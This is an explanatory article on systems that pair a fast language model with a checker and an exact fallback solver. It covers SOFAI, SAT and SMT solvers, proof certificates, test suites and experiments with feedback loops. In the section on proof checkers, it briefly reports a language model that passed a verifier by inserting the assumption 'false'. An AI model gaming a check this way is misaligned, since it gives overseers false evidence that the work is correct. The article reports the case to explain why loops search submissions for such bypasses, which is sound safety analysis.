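# Pairing a fast language model with an exact solver that takes over when the model fails

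## The parts: a language model, a checker, a controller and an exact solver

A language model is a program that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Given a list of exams and students, it will produce something that looks like a timetable within seconds. Some student may still have two exams at the same hour, because nothing in the way the model generates text enforces the rule against that. An exact solver, a much older kind of program, takes a problem written in a formal language, searches through the possible answers by explicit rules, and returns one that satisfies every condition or reports that none exists. The search can take a very long time on a large problem, and someone has to write the problem in the formal language first.

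Researchers pair language models with exact solvers to try to get quick answers where the model is right and reliable answers everywhere else. Most commonly, the language model goes first, a program checks its answer and sends any errors back for another try, and the exact solver takes over when the tries run out. Other systems run the solver first or let the model call it when needed.

Graph colouring is a small problem that shows how the parts fit together. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of vertices. The task is to colour every vertex so that no edge has the same colour at both ends, using at most a fixed number of colours. Many practical problems have this form. In the timetable problem, each exam is a vertex, an edge joins any two exams that share a student, and the colours are the time slots.

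The example graph has five vertices, A to E, and five edges, AB, AC, BC, CD and DE. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a sample prompt that allows two colours. None of the 32 ways to assign two colours is valid, because A, B and C form a triangle and so need three different colours. Three colours are enough, and 24 of the 243 possible assignments are valid. One of them gives A and D colour 1, B and E colour 2, and C colour 3.

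### The four parts and the basic loop

The fast language model proposes answers first. Khandelwal and colleagues' system, SOFAI-v2, uses Mistral-7B, a small language model. The prompt lists the graph's edges, states the number of colours, and asks for a colour for each vertex or the reply "NOT SOLVABLE".

The checker is an ordinary program that decides whether a proposed answer satisfies the formal problem. For graph colouring, it compares the colours at the two ends of each edge. It can also list the edges whose ends share a colour, and this list makes useful feedback possible.

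The controller chooses between accepting an answer, asking the fast model to try again, and calling the exact solver. In the simplest systems it is little more than a counter, though some also consider the time left or the model's confidence. Papers on SOFAI call this part the metacognitive module, after metacognition, the psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking.

SOFAI-v2's exact solver is DSATUR with backtracking, a colouring method that always picks the uncoloured vertex whose neighbours have the most different colours. If no colour is left for a vertex, the solver goes back and changes an earlier choice.

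In pseudocode the basic loop looks like this:

```
feedback = nothing
repeat up to BUDGET times:
    answer = fast_model(problem, feedback)
    errors = checker(problem, answer)
    if there are no errors:
        return answer
    feedback = errors
return exact_solver(problem)
```

BUDGET is the attempt budget, the number of tries the fast model gets. The last line is the escalation.

In the example with three colours, suppose the model first proposes colour 1 for A, C and E and colour 2 for B and D. The checker finds one bad edge, AC, and the feedback reports that A and C are adjacent and have the same colour. On the second try the model changes C to colour 3. All five edges now pass, so the controller accepts the colouring and the exact solver never runs.

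With two colours, no proposed colouring can pass, because even the best one breaks one edge of the triangle, so the model uses up its budget. DSATUR then gives colour 1 to C, which has the most neighbours, and colour 2 to A. B touches both, so no colour remains for it. Going back and swapping the two colours leads to the same dead end, so the solver reports that no colouring exists. With a third colour, it would have given B colour 3 and then coloured D and E without trouble.

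SOFAI-v2 also has a store of problems it has already solved, though the loop works without it. Before the model's first attempt, the system looks up similar past graphs and adds their solutions to the prompt.

### What an exact solver takes in and returns

DSATUR handles only graph colouring, but most exact solvers accept any problem that can be written in their input language. The written version is the problem's formal specification.

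A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes the simplest input, a formula over variables that are either true or false. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver returns values that make every clause true, or reports that no such values exist. In this form, the three-colour example has 15 variables, one for each pair of vertex and colour, such as "A has colour 1". Five clauses require every vertex to have a colour, and 15 more each forbid one edge from having a particular colour at both ends. If the solver gives a vertex two colours, either one works. The two-colour version needs only 10 variables and 15 clauses, and a SAT solver reports that it is unsatisfiable.

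Writing everything in terms of true and false gets clumsy once numbers are involved. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers avoid much of this by adding integers, real numbers, arrays and other kinds of data to SAT, each with its own rules (Hadzic, 2019, *Introduction to SMT with Z3*). For an SMT solver, the example becomes five integers between 1 and 3 and five statements such as "A is not equal to B". Z3 is a widely used SMT solver. According to Microsoft's guide, it replies "sat", "unsat" or, when it cannot settle a case, "unknown". After "sat", a further command retrieves the values. The guide calls these values a "model", which has nothing to do with language models.

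A constraint solver, such as CP-SAT in Google's OR-Tools library, takes in variables, the values each may have, and constraints that link them. A constraint can cover several variables, so a single rule that A, B and C must all differ can replace three inequalities. If only two colours are available, that rule alone shows that no solution exists. The user may also set an objective, such as using as few colours as possible. CP-SAT then reports whether it has found the best solution, found a solution but not proved it the best, shown that none exists, or run out of time without an answer.

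Planning problems differ in that the order of events matters. A classical planner takes a description of the available actions and objects, a starting state and a goal, usually written in a language called PDDL. It returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For example, a ferry that carries one car at a time can load a car, cross or unload. Each action has conditions, so a car can board only if the ferry is empty and on the same bank. The plan lists the loadings, crossings and unloadings that get every car to the right side. Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, built a SOFAI system for such problems. Its fast model is a language model they trained on plans, and its exact solver is one of two established planners, Fast Downward or LPG. The checker simulates the proposed plan and measures what share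 of the goals it reaches.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of checking

A solver or checker is sound if it never returns or accepts a wrong answer to the problem as formally stated. A solver is complete if, given enough time, it finds an answer whenever one exists and otherwise shows that there is none.

A sound solver's answer is guaranteed to be correct only for the problem as formally stated. Suppose someone copies the example graph and leaves out the edge BC. The remaining four edges form a simple chain, so the solver will correctly return a two-colouring, but that colouring is wrong for the graph the person had in mind.

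The two properties are also independent. A program that always replies "unknown" is sound but solves nothing. Many local search programs, which start from a rough answer and keep repairing it, return only valid solutions but can never show that none exists, so they are sound and incomplete. A language model alone has neither property, so Khandelwal and colleagues left it out of their comparison of running times with no time limit. The other systems would all finish eventually, but the model is not guaranteed to.

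The basic loop can be sound and complete even though the language model is neither. Every answer the loop returns has either passed the checker or come from the exact solver, so if both of those are sound, the loop is sound. The attempt budget is finite, so any problem the model cannot solve eventually reaches the solver. If the solver is also complete, then so is the loop, and the model's mistakes can only waste time.

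The argument fails if an answer can bypass the checker, which happens in SOFAI-v2 when the fast model replies "NOT SOLVABLE". There is then no colouring to check, and the system takes the reply as final. Khandelwal and colleagues list as a limitation that the model offers no certificate for such a claim, that is, no evidence that a program could verify. This is a serious limitation for their guarantee. If the model wrongly gave up on the three-colour example, the run would end with a false answer, so the whole system is not strictly complete, although they describe it that way. The obvious repair is to let only the exact solver declare a problem unsolvable.

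A complete solver's guarantee holds only if it has enough time, so it can still fail under a time limit. In their main experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues stopped any run that reached 200 seconds and counted it as a failure.

The design also depends on checking being fast, and for many problems it is much faster than solving. Checking a colouring of the example takes five comparisons. For a graph of 50 vertices it takes at most 1,225, one for each possible edge, while there are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign three colours to the vertices. A good solver never tries most of these, because one clash early in the search rules out a huge number at once. Even so, the worst-case running time of DSATUR with backtracking grows exponentially with the size of the graph, while the time for a check grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

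A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. Graph colouring with three or more colours is among the hardest problems in the class. Two colours are easier, because the colour of one vertex determines the colours of its neighbours, and a program can continue from there until it finishes or finds a clash.

A checker can quickly confirm a "yes", but a "no" is often much harder. In the example, the triangle proves that two colours are not enough, but a large graph can need more than three colours without containing any small pattern that shows why. Plans can also be very long. A program can check each step quickly, but the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs needs 1,048,575 moves, and a language model would have to write out every one.

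### Where "fast" and "slow" come from

These systems took the idea of putting a quick, fallible component in front of a careful one from psychology, through Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book's opening, Kahneman describes two kinds of mental activity, using terms he borrowed from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is automatic and nearly effortless, such as reading a word on a billboard. System 2 takes attention and effort, such as multiplying 17 by 24. In his account, System 1 runs all the time, and System 2 steps in when System 1 has no answer or when something surprising happens. The basic loop of these systems has much the same outline.

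*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020; AAAI conference, 2021) turned this into a research programme for AI. It contains more questions than designs, including the question of what should trigger the switch from one system to the other. It draws only "a very loose parallel" between Kahneman's systems and the two traditions of AI, learning from data and reasoning with explicit rules. Later papers often credit it with SOFAI, but the name and the architecture came slightly later, in a follow-up by several of the same people, *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021). The follow-up proposed "SlOw and Fast AI" (SOFAI), in which a fast solver handles every incoming problem and a slow solver runs only when the controller calls it.

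Psychologists have long argued about whether the mind divides neatly into two systems. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defended a distinction between two types of thinking but gave up the labels System 1 and System 2, partly because the labels suggest two separate systems in the brain. They also dropped speed from the definition. In their view, reflective thinking is distinguished by its use of working memory and by letting people reason about hypothetical situations. It is usually slower, but they consider it a fallacy to infer the type of thinking from its speed. Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, called the two systems "fictitious characters" and apologised to his colleagues for the terminology.

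These psychological objections matter little to the software. Fabiano and colleagues state that they did not design SOFAI to copy the brain, and a loop can return correct colourings however people think. One of the objections does have a counterpart in engineering, though. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that some answers are available only to slow thinking, and argues that it undermines the usual explanations of how people know when to switch. A machine with a reliable checker can switch when the check fails. Without one, deciding when to switch is difficult again, because the controller has to estimate whether the first answer is good enough.

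The labels are also relative. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) keeps the SOFAI arrangement but fills the slow role with a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to produce long chains of reasoning before it answers. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classes all language models as "System 2 machines" because they write their output one token at a time, and calls small classifiers that answer in a single step System 1. The original SOFAI definition gives him some support, because Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assumed that a fast solver takes the same time whatever the size of the problem. A language model that must write out a colour for each of 50 vertices does not meet that condition.

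The exact solver is not necessarily slow either. On graphs of 5 and 10 vertices, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded average times that round to zero seconds for DSATUR alone and one to three seconds for the combined system. On problems that small, the solver could have finished before the language model had written its first answer, so "fast model" is best read as a name for the part that tries first.

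## Checking a proposed answer

In the basic loop, a checker does far more damage by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. If it accepts a wrong answer, the run ends and the exact solver is never called. Rejecting a right answer wastes one of the model's tries. Enough wrong rejections will send the solver a problem the model had already solved, but the final answer will still be correct.

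A checker that wrongly rejects good answers can block every route to a solution if the system also checks the solver's answers. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, found this kind of fault while building a benchmark of combinatorial puzzles. A filter in one of their graph tools accepted only graphs whose vertices were in a standard order, so it rejected other valid graphs and they had to bypass it.

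It also helps if the checker is independent of whatever produced the answer. The scheduling system in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) has a checker that shares no code with its solver, CP-SAT. The checker tests each schedule against every constraint in the original problem and computes its objective value, ignoring the solver's report of success.

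### Scoring a colouring

For graph colouring, Khandelwal and colleagues use a score C, the share of edges whose ends differ in colour:

```
C = (edges whose ends have different colours) / (all edges)
```

If the model proposes A1, B2, C1, D2, E1 for the five-vertex example with two colours, where the number is the colour, edges AB, BC, CD and DE pass. AC fails because A and C both have colour 1, so the score is 4/5. No two-colouring can score higher, because at least one edge of triangle ABC always fails.

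Only a score of 1 counts as solved, and SOFAI-v2 sets its threshold there. Lower scores can be misleadingly high. Random guessing with k colours satisfies each edge with probability 1 − 1/k, so the average score is 0.5 with two colours and 0.9 with ten. A 50-vertex graph with half of all possible edges has about 612 edges, so a colouring that scores 0.99 still has about six bad edges. In the timetable problem, that means about six pairs of exams that each clash for at least one student.

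The formula covers only edges, so the checker also has to confirm that every vertex has a colour and that no colour exceeds the limit. Otherwise the colouring A1, B2, C3, D1, E2 would score 1 on the two-colour problem.

### Plans, systems and proofs

Many different plans may reach the same goal, so a checker cannot just compare a plan with a stored answer. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), which trains language models on logic and planning problems, therefore relies on VAL, the standard plan validator. VAL takes the PDDL files and the plan, then carries out the actions one at a time, as *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes. It tests each action's conditions before applying it, and compares the final state with the goal. In a ferry problem, for example, a plan fails at the step where it loads a second car while the first is still aboard, or at the end if it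 has left a car behind.

Longer plans take longer to check. Passing the check means that the plan works, but a plan with a lower cost may exist. When cost matters, ProtoReasoning uses the Fast Downward planner to find the lowest possible cost and compares the model's plan with that.

VAL itself could contain mistakes. Some planning problems have actions that take time and overlap, and the rules for these are intricate. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that VAL implements these rules in C++ code that is hard to inspect, which partly defeats the purpose of a simple checker. The paper proposes a validator with a machine-checked proof that it follows a short written definition of the rules.

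Sometimes the answer is a design that must behave correctly in every situation, such as the control program for the traffic lights at a crossing. A model checker takes a formal description of the system and a property, such as "the two roads never have a green light together", and examines every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the tool can usually return the sequence of events that led to the violation, which is useful feedback for the language model. A pass covers every possible run of the system as described, while simulation covers only the runs tried.

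The drawback is the number of states, since ten independent components with ten states each already give ten billion combinations. The state space must also be finite, and Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that this can be impossible to ensure when variables may be any integer. They compute limits for each variable in advance and deliberately make them wide, because a limit that is too narrow could exclude a reachable state and cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

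For mathematical statements and claims about programs, the checker can be a proof kernel, the small core of a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean. The kernel tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects even a correct argument if it skips a step. Most of the work is therefore in writing the proof in full formal detail.

An accepted proof establishes the theorem as stated only if the assumptions in its file hold. Proof assistants let users mark a gap to fill in later or add their own axioms, and program verifiers have similar features. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that a language model in an earlier project learned to pass a verifier by inserting the assumption "false", from which every claim follows. A loop that uses a proof checker therefore has to search submissions for such bypasses.

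Some verifiers, such as Verus, have no kernel. Verus checks Rust programs by translating each program and its specification into queries for Z3, and it accepts the program if Z3 returns "unsat" for all of them. An "unsat" result means Z3 has determined that no counterexample exists, so Verus's verdict depends on Z3 being correct.

### Proving that no solution exists

Anyone can check a proposed colouring or plan directly, but the answer "no solution exists" gives a checker nothing to test. The same is true of the claim that a solution is the best, because it means that no better one exists.

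The checker cannot distinguish a model's bare "not solvable" from a guess, and Khandelwal and colleagues concede that accepting it can bias their results.

When the model claims that a problem has no solution, it could sometimes supply evidence that is easy to check. For example, a graph cannot be two-coloured if and only if it contains a closed loop with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle. If the system required the model to name the loop, the checker would only have to confirm that its edges are in the graph and that their number is odd. For three or more colours, nobody knows of a similarly simple kind of evidence that works for every graph.

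Modern SAT solvers get round this by writing a proof as they search, which can be long. The proof is a log of the clauses the solver deduced, in order, as *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) explains. It ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Here is such a proof for the two-colour example, where "A1" means that A has colour 1:

```
Clauses from the graph
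 1  A1 or A2      4  not A1 or not B1      7  not A2 or not C2
 2  B1 or B2      5  not A2 or not B2      8  not B1 or not C1
 3  C1 or C2      6  not A1 or not C1      9  not B2 or not C2

Proof
10  not A1          using 4, 2, 6, 3, 9
11  empty clause    using 10, 1, 5, 2, 7, 3, 8
```

To check line 10, a program assumes the opposite, that A has colour 1. Clause 4 then rules out colour 1 for B, so clause 2 forces B to have colour 2. Clauses 6 and 3 likewise force C to have colour 2. Clause 9 forbids B and C from both having colour 2, so A cannot have colour 1. Line 11 repeats the argument for colour 2, which leaves A with no colour. The check does not use the formula's other six clauses, which are about D, E and their edges.

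The example follows a format called LRAT, in which each line lists the clauses it depends on. The older DRAT format has no such list, so its checkers must search for the right clauses. LRAT checkers skip that search, so they can be small enough for people to prove them correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that with the solver CaDiCaL, LRAT checking is now faster than solving. The SAT competitions require entrants to produce proofs in formats like these. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) points out that if a proof passes the check, the formula is unsatisfiable even if the solver that wrote the proof has bugs.

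Checking that a graph can be coloured with five colours can be much easier than checking that four are not enough. *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (Heule and Przybocki, 2026) presents a small graph that needs five colours and can be drawn in the plane with every edge exactly one unit long. It has 449 vertices and 2,198 edges. The paper includes a five-colouring, which a program can check with 2,198 comparisons, one per edge. To show that four colours are not enough, Heule and Przybocki ran the solver CaDiCaL for 8,266 seconds (over two hours), then passed its proof to a separate checker. A smaller graph can take longer, since CaDiCaL needed only about three seconds to rule out four colours for an earlier graph with 509 vertices.

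Outside plain SAT, checking a proof can still take too much time or memory. In MaxSAT, the goal is to find the best solution when no assignment satisfies every clause. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), writing the proof added a median of 19% to the solving time, but checking it took about 43 times as long as solving. The checker ran out of time or memory on 210 of 695 proofs, and the researchers judged it too slow for practical use.

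Wang and Abdulaziz note that in planning, a proof that no plan exists can be exponentially longer than the problem. Some of these proofs are short, though. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) builds certificates on a property that holds at the start, that no action can break, and that every goal state violates. Suppose the goal is to have two cars on the ferry at once. The property "at most one car is aboard" holds at the start, and no action can break it because a car can board only an empty ferry, so the goal is out of reach. The certificates also track costs, so they can prove that no lower-cost plan exists.

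### When solvers and proof checkers are wrong

The argument that the basic loop is sound assumes a sound solver, but widely used solvers have bugs. Philipp had AI agents build new checkers with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and found several bugs by comparing these checkers with existing tools. One test asked Z3 for a set B of numbers between 0 and 3 that contains 0, such that B combined with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but Z3 returned "unsat".

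Proof checkers failed too. A widely used LRAT checker accepted an empty clause with no supporting clauses, so it wrongly verified that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Another checker, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because a leading zero can mark a number in base eight. Philipp reported these faults in November 2026, and the Z3 developers fixed some of those in Z3 within days.

Another solver, Sundance, produced a correct proof of the wrong problem. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it found a contradiction in a problem that no longer contained one. Even a perfect proof checker would accept that proof unless it also read the original problem independently and compared the proof with it.

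The last step in checking a proof is to read the checker's verdict correctly. The search behind *A 112-Vertex Counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture* (2026), which made extensive use of OpenAI's models, accepts a proof only if the proof checker drat-trim exits normally and prints one exact line ending in "VERIFIED". Its author tested it with a run that exited normally but printed "NOT VERIFIED". A controller that looked only for the word "VERIFIED" would have accepted that run.

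Checking adds time, though not always much. On 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to Z3, Philipp's checkers took about as long to certify the answers as the original verification had taken.

### Test suites

For computer programs, the usual checker is a test suite, a set of inputs with the results the program should give. Tests are quick to run and need no formal specification. But they cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all, which means a test suite is not a sound checker.

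Tests can miss an error because they never run the faulty part of the program, or because they run it but check only superficial behaviour (*SWE-ABS*, 2026). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test for a curve-fitting function that covered missing data only where both coordinates were missing, so an incorrect repair passed.

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, counts a repair as correct if the project's tests pass, so researchers can use it to measure how often wrong repairs pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a version with human-screened tasks, an average of 7.8% of the passing repairs from three systems were wrong, according to a study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 36 tasks that had too few. On the affected tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of the 584 repairs that had passed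 were wrong. In a loop that stops when the tests pass, each of those would have ended the run with a faulty program.

Tests can also reject good programs, for instance by demanding details of one particular solution. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in tests written by language models, across 619 tasks and more than 82,000 candidate repairs. A good suite had to fail on the original bug, accept the correct repairs and reject the incorrect ones. The best configuration met all three conditions on only 9.21% of tasks, although its tests failed on the original bug and passed the reference repair on 59.29%. A system that lets the model write its own tests therefore has a weak checker, even if the tests look sensible.

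### Language models as checkers

Many answers cannot be fully checked by a formal test. Reports on damaged medical devices, for example, mix serial numbers with free text. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, compare the numbers exactly and use similarity scores for the text. A language model could judge the answers instead, and testing it on problems whose correct verdict is known shows how far to trust it.

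In *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge 4,640 single steps of reasoning, half of them faulty. GPT-4, the best model at the time, judged 87.7% correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly about 27% of the time.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether twelve open-weight models could recognize assignments that broke at least one clause of a SAT formula, which can be checked mechanically. When the models had to answer in one word, ten did no better than chance at telling valid assignments from invalid ones. When they could write out their working, eleven rejected at least 90% of the invalid assignments, and the twelfth rejected 73%.

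The models then failed to act on these verdicts. When they were asked to solve the formula and a tool or user offered the same bad assignment, they returned it as their own answer 93% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-32B returned every bad assignment, even though it had rejected all of them when judging. These models have at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. Still, they are a good reason to have ordinary code decide whether to accept or reject an answer, even when a model supplies the verdict.

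Larger models also misjudge whether a solution exists. Pati and colleagues tested twelve models without tools on 329 problems, about 31% of which were unsolvable. GPT-5.5, the best of them, judged solvability correctly on 79.0% of the problems and gave a fully correct answer, including a valid solution where one existed, on 66.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged solvability correctly on 72.0%, largely because it usually said that a solution existed. It recognised only 16.8% of the unsolvable problems and gave fully correct answers on 18.5% of all problems. Some models made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable problem unsolvable when they failed to find a solution.

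## Retrying the model with feedback

When the checker rejects an answer, the controller can ask the model the same question again, or it can describe the mistake and ask for a repair. Most systems describe the mistake, but several experiments have found that simply asking again works about as well. Language models respond to feedback less predictably than people, who usually do better on a second try if someone tells them what went wrong.

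### The loop in SOFAI-v2

Khandelwal and colleagues give SOFAI-v2 the following routine for each graph:

1. The controller searches its memory for past graphs with a similar size, edge density and chromatic number (the smallest number of colours that works), and adds their solutions to the prompt.
2. Mistral-7B proposes a colouring.
3. The checker scores the colouring, and a perfect score ends the run.
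4. Otherwise, a program finds every edge whose ends share a colour and puts each one into a fixed sentence, such as "Vertices A and B are adjacent but have the same color". It also reports any use of too many colours.
5. The next prompt includes the earlier colourings and their errors. It can also include a small piece of the graph, correctly coloured, as an example.
6. The controller looks at whether the answers are getting better. If they are not, or if the rounds run out, it calls DSATUR.

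The memory compares graphs only by summary numbers. Two graphs can have the same summary numbers but quite different edges, so a retrieved solution is more useful as an example of the task than as a partial answer.

Khandelwal and colleagues describe step 6 in two ways. In the main text, each score must improve on the previous one. In the pseudocode, the controller compares the error messages from successive rounds and escalates when a pattern repeats. These rules can give different results. If the model breaks a different edge each round, its score stays the same while its error message changes, so it fails the first rule without triggering escalation under the second.

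The sample prompts show how easily feedback can go wrong. In one, the model has given colour 1 to A, B and E and colour 2 to C and D, so the bad edges are AB and CD. The sample feedback lists AB and BC, so a model that followed it would try to change an edge that was already correct and would miss CD. Another sample allows only two colours but gives, as a helpful example, a three-colouring of the triangle ABC, which is the reason the problem has no solution. These may be mistakes in the write-up rather than in the software, but a program that writes feedback needs testing as much as the checker does.

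Success rates rose over five rounds of the loop. On solvable graphs with five vertices, Mistral-7B went from about 20% to nearly 80%. On graphs with ten vertices, it went from about 60% to 85% when the graphs were unsolvable and from about 40% to 60% on an even mix of solvable and unsolvable ones. All of these figures are higher than they would be for a single run, because a problem counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

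The gain on unsolvable graphs is weak evidence that feedback helps. The model can succeed there only by replying "NOT SOLVABLE", which the system accepts without evidence, and an error message after every attempt may just make that reply more likely. A program that always gave that reply would score 100% on the unsolvable graphs and 50% on the mix.

Retrying with feedback did improve results on the five-vertex graphs, but more tries would have produced much of the gain anyway. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five tries would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. Khandelwal and colleagues did not ask the same question five times without feedback, which would have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the extra tries.

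### SOFAI-LM

SOFAI-LM, the system in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, uses this loop but falls back on a reasoning model instead of an exact solver, so it loses the guarantee that an exact solver provides. A checker could still catch a wrong colouring from the reasoning model, but the system would have no other solver to try.

In the main experiments, the fast model is Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the slow model is DeepSeek R1 8B. The researchers tested them on graphs of 5 to 25 vertices, with 100 graphs of each size, and on DebugBench, a collection of short programs that each contain one planted bug. For programs, the checker is the online judge of the practice site LeetCode, which runs hidden tests and returns the share that passed, along with the input, expected output and actual output of the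 last failure.

The researchers also varied the feedback and the memory. Multi-line feedback puts each clash on its own numbered line, while single-line feedback lists them all in one sentence. Minimal memory stores only past problems and their correct solutions, while extended memory adds every failed attempt and the feedback on it. On 25-vertex graphs, multi-line feedback beat single-line feedback with either memory, and minimal memory beat extended memory. The best pairing solved 42% of the graphs in an average of 27 seconds. The researchers cite this analysis as their reason for using single-line feedback on DebugBench, but they don't explain the switch.

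The reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 8B, solved 2% of the 25-vertex graphs on its own. On DebugBench, SOFAI-LM repaired 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, while DeepSeek alone repaired 37% and 40%. The comparison favors SOFAI-LM because Granite had up to 15 tries with a checker and DeepSeek had one try without. Running DeepSeek in the same loop would be a fairer comparison. The paper also reports 42% for both the best feedback variant and the complete system, so DeepSeek seems to have solved few of the graphs that Granite failed on.

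The paper's claims about speed conflict. The first set of results describes the reasoning model as "faster on average", then concludes that the loop solves many more problems in much less time. In the last set, the reasoning model takes significantly longer on 25-vertex graphs. The supplement's descriptions of its plots suggest that the answer depends mostly on graph size. Granite's own reasoning mode was faster than the loop on graphs of 5 to 15 vertices and slower on graphs of 20 and 25. Other pairings fit this pattern less well. With Llama 3.1 as the fast model, the loop took slightly longer than DeepSeek, and the descriptions for the Qwen reasoning model also conflict. The results therefore support the claim of a large time saving only for the larger graphs and some pairs of models.

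### LLM-Modulo

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a loop that normally has no exact solver to take over when the model fails. Several checkers, called critics, examine each answer. Hard critics test correctness, for instance by running a plan through VAL or adding up the cost of a trip. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can themselves be language models. A controller merges the problems they find into one prompt and sends it back to the model.

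The system returns only answers that pass every hard critic, so it is as sound as those critics. It is incomplete because, when the tries run out, no solver takes over and the user gets no answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately left out the solver. A solver accepts only problems that fit its input language, whereas a designer can add another critic for a budget or a personal preference without changing the rest of the system. They concede that a solver may use orders of magnitude fewer resources on problems it can handle.

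Their planning results show how much the loop depends on the model's proposals. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot arm stacks blocks into a required arrangement, feedback from VAL raised success to 82% within 15 rounds. In Logistics, another standard planning test, success reached 70%. The loop reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the actions and objects misleading names. VAL works equally well with either set of names, but the model rarely proposed a plausible plan when the names were misleading.

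In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the design on four tasks written in ordinary language. In Travel Planner, the model must produce an itinerary that respects a budget and rules such as a hotel's minimum stay. The other three tasks come from the Natural Plan benchmark: planning a route through several cities with limited flights, scheduling meetings with friends around a city, and finding a time when several people are free. The table compares a single attempt with a loop of up to ten rounds.

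| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every figure rose, though on Travel Planner the best model still found no acceptable itinerary for three out of four queries. In some tasks, accuracy on the hardest problems improved very little. For example, on trips through ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 correct answers out of 200.

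Gundawar and colleagues mostly used the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics, so the feedback followed the same rules as the final grading. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write those rules. The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo write critics from a description of the task, and after small fixes these worked as well as the originals. A critic can still miss part of the task. For example, the goal of the meeting task is to see as many friends as possible, but its critic checks that nobody is in the wrong place at the wrong time, not whether a better schedule exists.

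### Does the content of the feedback matter?

The loop gives the model more tries, uses a checker to pick out any correct answer, shows the model its earlier failures, and explains what was wrong with them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, studied the parts of the loop separately to see which of these changes mattered.

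They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The graph-colouring problems used small graphs with just enough colours, so every problem had a solution and the model could not score by giving up. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and each prompt contained all earlier answers and the feedback on them.

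In one version, GPT-4 checked its own answers and wrote its own criticism. In three others, a sound checker reported only that the answer was wrong, only the first error, or all the errors. The researchers then removed the feedback and the history, sent the original question repeatedly, and used the sound checker to pick out the first correct answer. As a final control, they also removed the checker and took the most common of 15 answers.

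| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
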